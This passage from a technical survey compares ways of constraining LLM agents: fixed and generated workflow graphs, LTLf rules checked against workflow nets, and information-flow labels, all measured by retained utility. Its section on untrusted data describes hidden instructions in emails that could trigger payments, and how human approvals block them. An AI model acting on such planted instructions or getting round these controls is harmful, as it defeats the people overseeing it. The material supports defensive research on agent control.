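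*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye et al., 2025) reports large gains from a strict version of this design. An expert writes the procedure as a program, an ordinary engine runs it, and the model handles bounded subtasks but never chooses the path. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system passed 35.56% of its tasks, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, an earlier system. It violated 11 constraints to ATLAS's 275 and took 10.2 steps on average instead of 14.0. The expert's knowledge of the procedure probably accounts for some of the gain, so the ratio of the pass rates, 1.98, does not measure retained utility alone.

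In Gharzeddine and Saab's tests, narrow tools lowered success far more than a fixed order did. A developer can avoid some of this loss by withholding only the actions the guarantee covers and leaving harmless reading tools available everywhere.

### Choosing a graph or writing one for each task

Yue and colleagues sort workflow designs by how much of the graph can change for a particular task. A system may use the same graph for every task, select from existing graphs, generate a new one, or edit the graph during the run.

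*GraphFlow* (2026) describes an agent that mainly selects workflow diagrams from a repository, though it can also write or edit them. The agent can then fill in a diagram's parameters and launch it. After launch, the diagram determines the order of steps, and a model takes part only in steps marked for it. The system records what models, people and outside services return, so an auditor can replay the run.

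If developers have verified every graph in such a library, their guarantees still hold within each graph but don't cover the model's choice of graph. In the office example, the single graph covers 80% of complaints and the agent completes 95% of those, or 76% of all complaints. If a library covers 95% of complaints, the model picks the right graph 90% of the time, and every complaint sent to the wrong graph fails, the office completes 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%. If the model picked the right graph less than about 84% of the time, the office would complete more complaints with the single graph.

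A model can also write a workflow graph for each task, and software then checks the graph before running it. About half of the model-written workflows in Wang and colleagues' test passed the check, so a system might need two drafts for each accepted graph. A graph that passes may still be wrong for the task.

*FlowSteer* compares these options on 1,438 questions from twelve datasets in mathematics, question answering and programming. A small trained model builds the graph from 12 kinds of step, such as planning, writing code and verifying. GPT-4o-mini carries out the steps.

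| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One fixed graph | 63.08 |
| Selection among predefined templates | 63.53 |
| Generated graph, trained without a reward for control structures | 64.21 |
| Generated graph, full training | 72.37 |

Most datasets have only 128 questions, so the top three scores are too close to rank. The fixed graph and the templates have similar averages but differ more on some types of problem. Selection raised the score on basic programming problems from 60.94 to 73.43 but reduced correct answers on competition mathematics problems from seven to three out of 30.

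The last two rows differ only in training. Training rewarded the full version for including at least one branch, loop or parallel section, so its extra eight points don't come from giving the agent more freedom.

FlowSteer runs each step as the model adds it and shows the model the result, so neither generated graph is a predeclared workflow. In one coin-counting problem, the model added a planning step and then a coding step, saw the answer 610, and only then decided to add a verifying step. The software checks syntax and a few constraints, such as whether there is a verifying step, but the paper describes no soundness check.

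A version of FlowSteer that writes the whole graph at once is the closest match to generating a graph before execution. It scored lower than the single fixed graph on at least seven of the twelve datasets and higher on at least three. Generating a new graph for each task is therefore not necessarily better than using one good graph for all of them.

The system closest to a free agent in these tests is Workflow-R1, which chooses its next operation after each result and can answer at any time. It averaged 64.80. The fixed graph scored 0.97 times as much, and the full FlowSteer scored 1.12 times as much. Workflow-R1 tended to answer too early on complex problems. None of the tasks involves changing records or waiting for other people, so these ratios are weak evidence about office work.

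*FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu et al., 2026) starts from records of past work. A process mining program finds the usual pattern of tool calls, and FlowScout turns each call into a slot in a graph. It adds one model step to interpret the request and another to write the answer. It then tries up to 30 versions of the graph on past requests, using an LLM to propose edits after failures, and keeps the version that scores best on a separate set.

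On requests about finance, sports, travel and weather, FlowScout's graphs averaged 0.738 on a 0-to-1 scale, as graded by another model. A ReAct agent using the same model as FlowScout averaged 0.627, which gives a retained utility of 1.18. In ten repeated runs, FlowScout's scores also varied 62% less than the ReAct agent's, relative to their averages. However, the graphs took twice as long, at 22.8 seconds per request compared with 11.4 for the agent.

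In finance, the mined graph with its added model steps scored 0.212 before refinement, below ReAct's 0.611, and 0.735 after it. When the search started from an empty graph, it reached 0.562. Starting from the graph mined from the records helped, but most of the improvement came from running candidate graphs and correcting their failures.

These graphs leave the choice of tool open. In finance, each slot can call any of 341 tools, so the graph fixes the order of the slots but hardly limits what happens in them. This helps the graph work with new tools. Retained utility fell only from 1.20 to 1.12 when unfamiliar tools that did similar jobs replaced the finance tools. FlowScout accepts any graph with at least one complete path from request to answer, so other paths may still fail to reach an answer. The tasks needed at most six tool calls, and results might be worse on longer ones.

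### Rules that forbid some orders and allow the rest

A graph permits only the orders it contains. A *declarative specification* instead lists rules and permits every order that breaks none of them. Developers can write such rules in *linear temporal logic over finite traces* (LTLf), a formal language for describing sequences of events that come to an end. Three of its operators are enough for the complaints office:

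- G φ means that φ holds at every event from now on.
- Y φ means that φ held at the previous event.
- φ S ψ (read "φ since ψ") means that ψ held at some event up to now and φ has held at every event after it.

Let "return" stand for processing a returned questionnaire. Two possible rules are:

G (archive → Y (¬archive S evaluate))

G (archive → ¬((¬return ∧ ¬timeout) S send))

The first rule allows the office to archive a complaint only after evaluating it. The second forbids archiving a complaint while the office is waiting for a questionnaire to be returned.

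In the earlier run, the office registered, processed, evaluated and archived a complaint without sending a questionnaire. This run satisfies the first rule because the evaluation comes before archiving, and the second because no questionnaire was sent. But the fixed net rejects it at the last step.

With only two rules, the office could archive a complaint it had never registered, or one whose result had just failed the check. Omitting a rule lets bad cases through, unlike omitting an arrow from a graph, which tends to block good ones.

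Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, offer a safer starting point. Their method translates a sound workflow net into rules, provided that no place in the net ever holds more than one token. It writes one rule for each place:

- For the start place, the transitions that take its token can occur only once in total.
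- For the end place, the last event must be a transition that puts a token there.
- For any other place, G (x → Y (¬x S y)), where x is any transition that takes a token from the place and y is any transition that puts one there.

The third rule works because a transition can take a token from a place only if another transition has put one there since the last removal. When the place holds at most one token, this condition is met exactly when the token is available. Barbaro and colleagues prove that the rules accept all the runs of the net and no others. The translation therefore allows no additional runs until someone drops or relaxes a rule.

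The complaint net has ten places and so gives ten rules. The rule for q3 is:

G (archive → Y (¬archive S (return ∨ timeout)))

This rule forces every complaint to go through the questionnaire. The office can replace it with the rule against archiving while a questionnaire is out and keep the other nine rules. A complaint that needs no questionnaire can then finish, but a complaint whose result fails the check still goes back for processing. If the office never rejects a result, the number of permitted sequences of recorded steps rises from 42 to 44. Both new sequences omit the questionnaire, and one includes a check.

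The translation doesn't need to list the net's markings, and the total length of the rules grows in proportion to the number of arrows. Translating a net with 200 transitions, derived from a Dutch municipality's building permit records, took 12 milliseconds.

Separate rules also make it easier to find where real work departs from the model. In another municipality's log of 975 cases, 77 of the 129 rules were broken at least once. Three cases broke a rule that required a permit decision, or coordination of the application, before staff set the decision status. According to the log, these applications needed no permit, so the office might relax that rule. Rules that most cases broke probably reflected faults in the model.

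Software can enforce the rules by turning each one into an automaton and blocking any action that would violate it. Testing the rules one at a time isn't enough. Suppose archiving requires a manager's approval, and the manager can't approve a complaint after the reply has gone out. An agent that sends the reply without approval has broken neither rule, but the case can never finish. To detect this before the agent sends the reply, software has to combine the automata, and the combined automaton can be very large.

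Barbaro and colleagues didn't run an agent under such rules, so they couldn't measure retained utility. The closest evidence comes from the customer-service tests, where PolicyGuard blocked some forbidden changes without reducing the number of permitted changes the agent reliably completed.

### Restricting the influence of untrusted data

Information-flow rules also leave the order of steps open but restrict which data can influence an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied them to an agent that plans one step at a time. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. Once untrusted text has entered the agent's working context, a consequential action, such as a payment, needs a person's approval. Sending data to people who already have permission to read it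 is exempt.

The system stores untrusted results in variables, which the agent can pass to tools without reading them. If the agent needs to read one, it can first ask a person to endorse the content, which keeps the agent's context trusted. The agent can therefore follow instructions in an email, which a single-shot planner can't do. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. In the complaints office, the agent could file a questionnaire without reading it, but would need a person's consent to pay a refund after reading it.

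Kolluri and colleagues compared their agent, Prudentia, with three others on AgentDojo. Prudentia is given the labels and rules and has to explain its plan before it opens a variable. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action, while a labelled version of it asks for approval only when the rules require it. Fides, an earlier system, hides untrusted data, but its planner isn't given the rules.

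| Model | Agent | Tasks completed, approvals allowed | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | Basic with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | Fides | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | Basic with labels | 72.2% | 39.4 | 38.4% |
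| GPT-4o | Fides | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% |

The approvals are totals over all completed tasks, averaged over five runs. An unprotected free agent would complete as many tasks as the basic agent with unlimited approvals. Relative to that baseline, Prudentia's retained utility with GPT-5 is 1.11 with approvals and 1.01 without them. With GPT-4o, it is 0.85 with approvals and 0.59 without them. The rules hardly limited the stronger model, while the weaker one had trouble working with hidden data.

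The number of approvals is probably lower than it would be in real use. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person grants every request, and they count only requests made in successful runs. In most failed runs, the agent repeatedly attempted actions that the rules blocked, and a real user would see those requests as well. They also warn that people who get many requests start approving them without reading. The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels.

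If the labels are correct and people review requests properly, a hidden instruction can't cause a consequential action. The rules don't prevent the model's own mistakes. They also don't require steps to happen in any particular order, so an agent that had read only trusted data could pay a refund before anyone had evaluated the complaint.

### Recognising when to hand over a case

Most of these designs will still meet cases they can't complete. The earlier cost model gives every uncovered case the handover value h, which assumes that the system recognises all of them. Suppose instead that it recognises a share d of the uncovered cases and wrongly hands over a share a of the covered ones. Each uncovered case that it misses goes down the wrong path and does harm w, measured on the same scale as a success. Then:

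retained utility = [c·((1 − a)·s + a·h) + (1 − c)·(d·h − (1 − d)·w)] / f

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the graph covers 800 of 1,000 complaints. As before, s = 0.95, f = 0.85 and h = 0.5. Let w = 1, so one mishandled complaint cancels out one success.

| Recognition | Missed | False handovers | All handovers | Net value | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 200 | 860 | 1.01 |
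| Moderate | 50 | 40 | 190 | 767 | 0.90 |
| Cautious | 10 | 160 | 350 | 773 | 0.91 |
| None | 200 | 0 | 0 | 560 | 0.66 |

With moderate recognition, the agent keeps 760 covered complaints and completes 722 of them. The 150 correct handovers add 75, the 40 false ones add 20, and the 50 missed complaints subtract 50. The total is 767, well below the 860 that perfect recognition would give.

Each missed complaint lowers the total by h + w = 1.5, and each false handover lowers it by s − h = 0.45. The system should therefore hand over a complaint when the chance that the graph doesn't cover it exceeds (s − h)/(s + w), or 23%. The cautious system gets slightly more value than the moderate one, but it sends staff nearly twice as many complaints. If their time is scarce, h should be lower and the moderate system might be better.

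How well a system recognises uncovered cases depends on what triggers the handover. If a withdrawal arrives as a separate kind of event and the graph has no transition for it, software can detect the problem immediately. But if a model mistakes the withdrawal letter for a returned questionnaire, every later step is permitted and nothing triggers a handover. The labels that Kolluri and colleagues use avoid this problem for untrusted data, because they depend on where text came from, not on how a model interprets it. The drawback is that the agent may also have to ask about harmless text.

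False handovers also occur in practice, and they accounted for more than half of PolicyGuide's failures in the telecom audit.

The office could instead hand complaints to a free agent. In the earlier example, that agent completes 65% of the uncovered complaints and 90% of the covered ones. With perfect recognition, the combined system completes 890 complaints, a retained utility of 1.05. A false handover then lowers the chance of completing a complaint by only 0.05, so the system can be cautious. The graph's guarantee doesn't apply to complaints handed to the free agent, but the office could still hold that agent to separate rules, such as the one against archiving while a questionnaire is outstanding.
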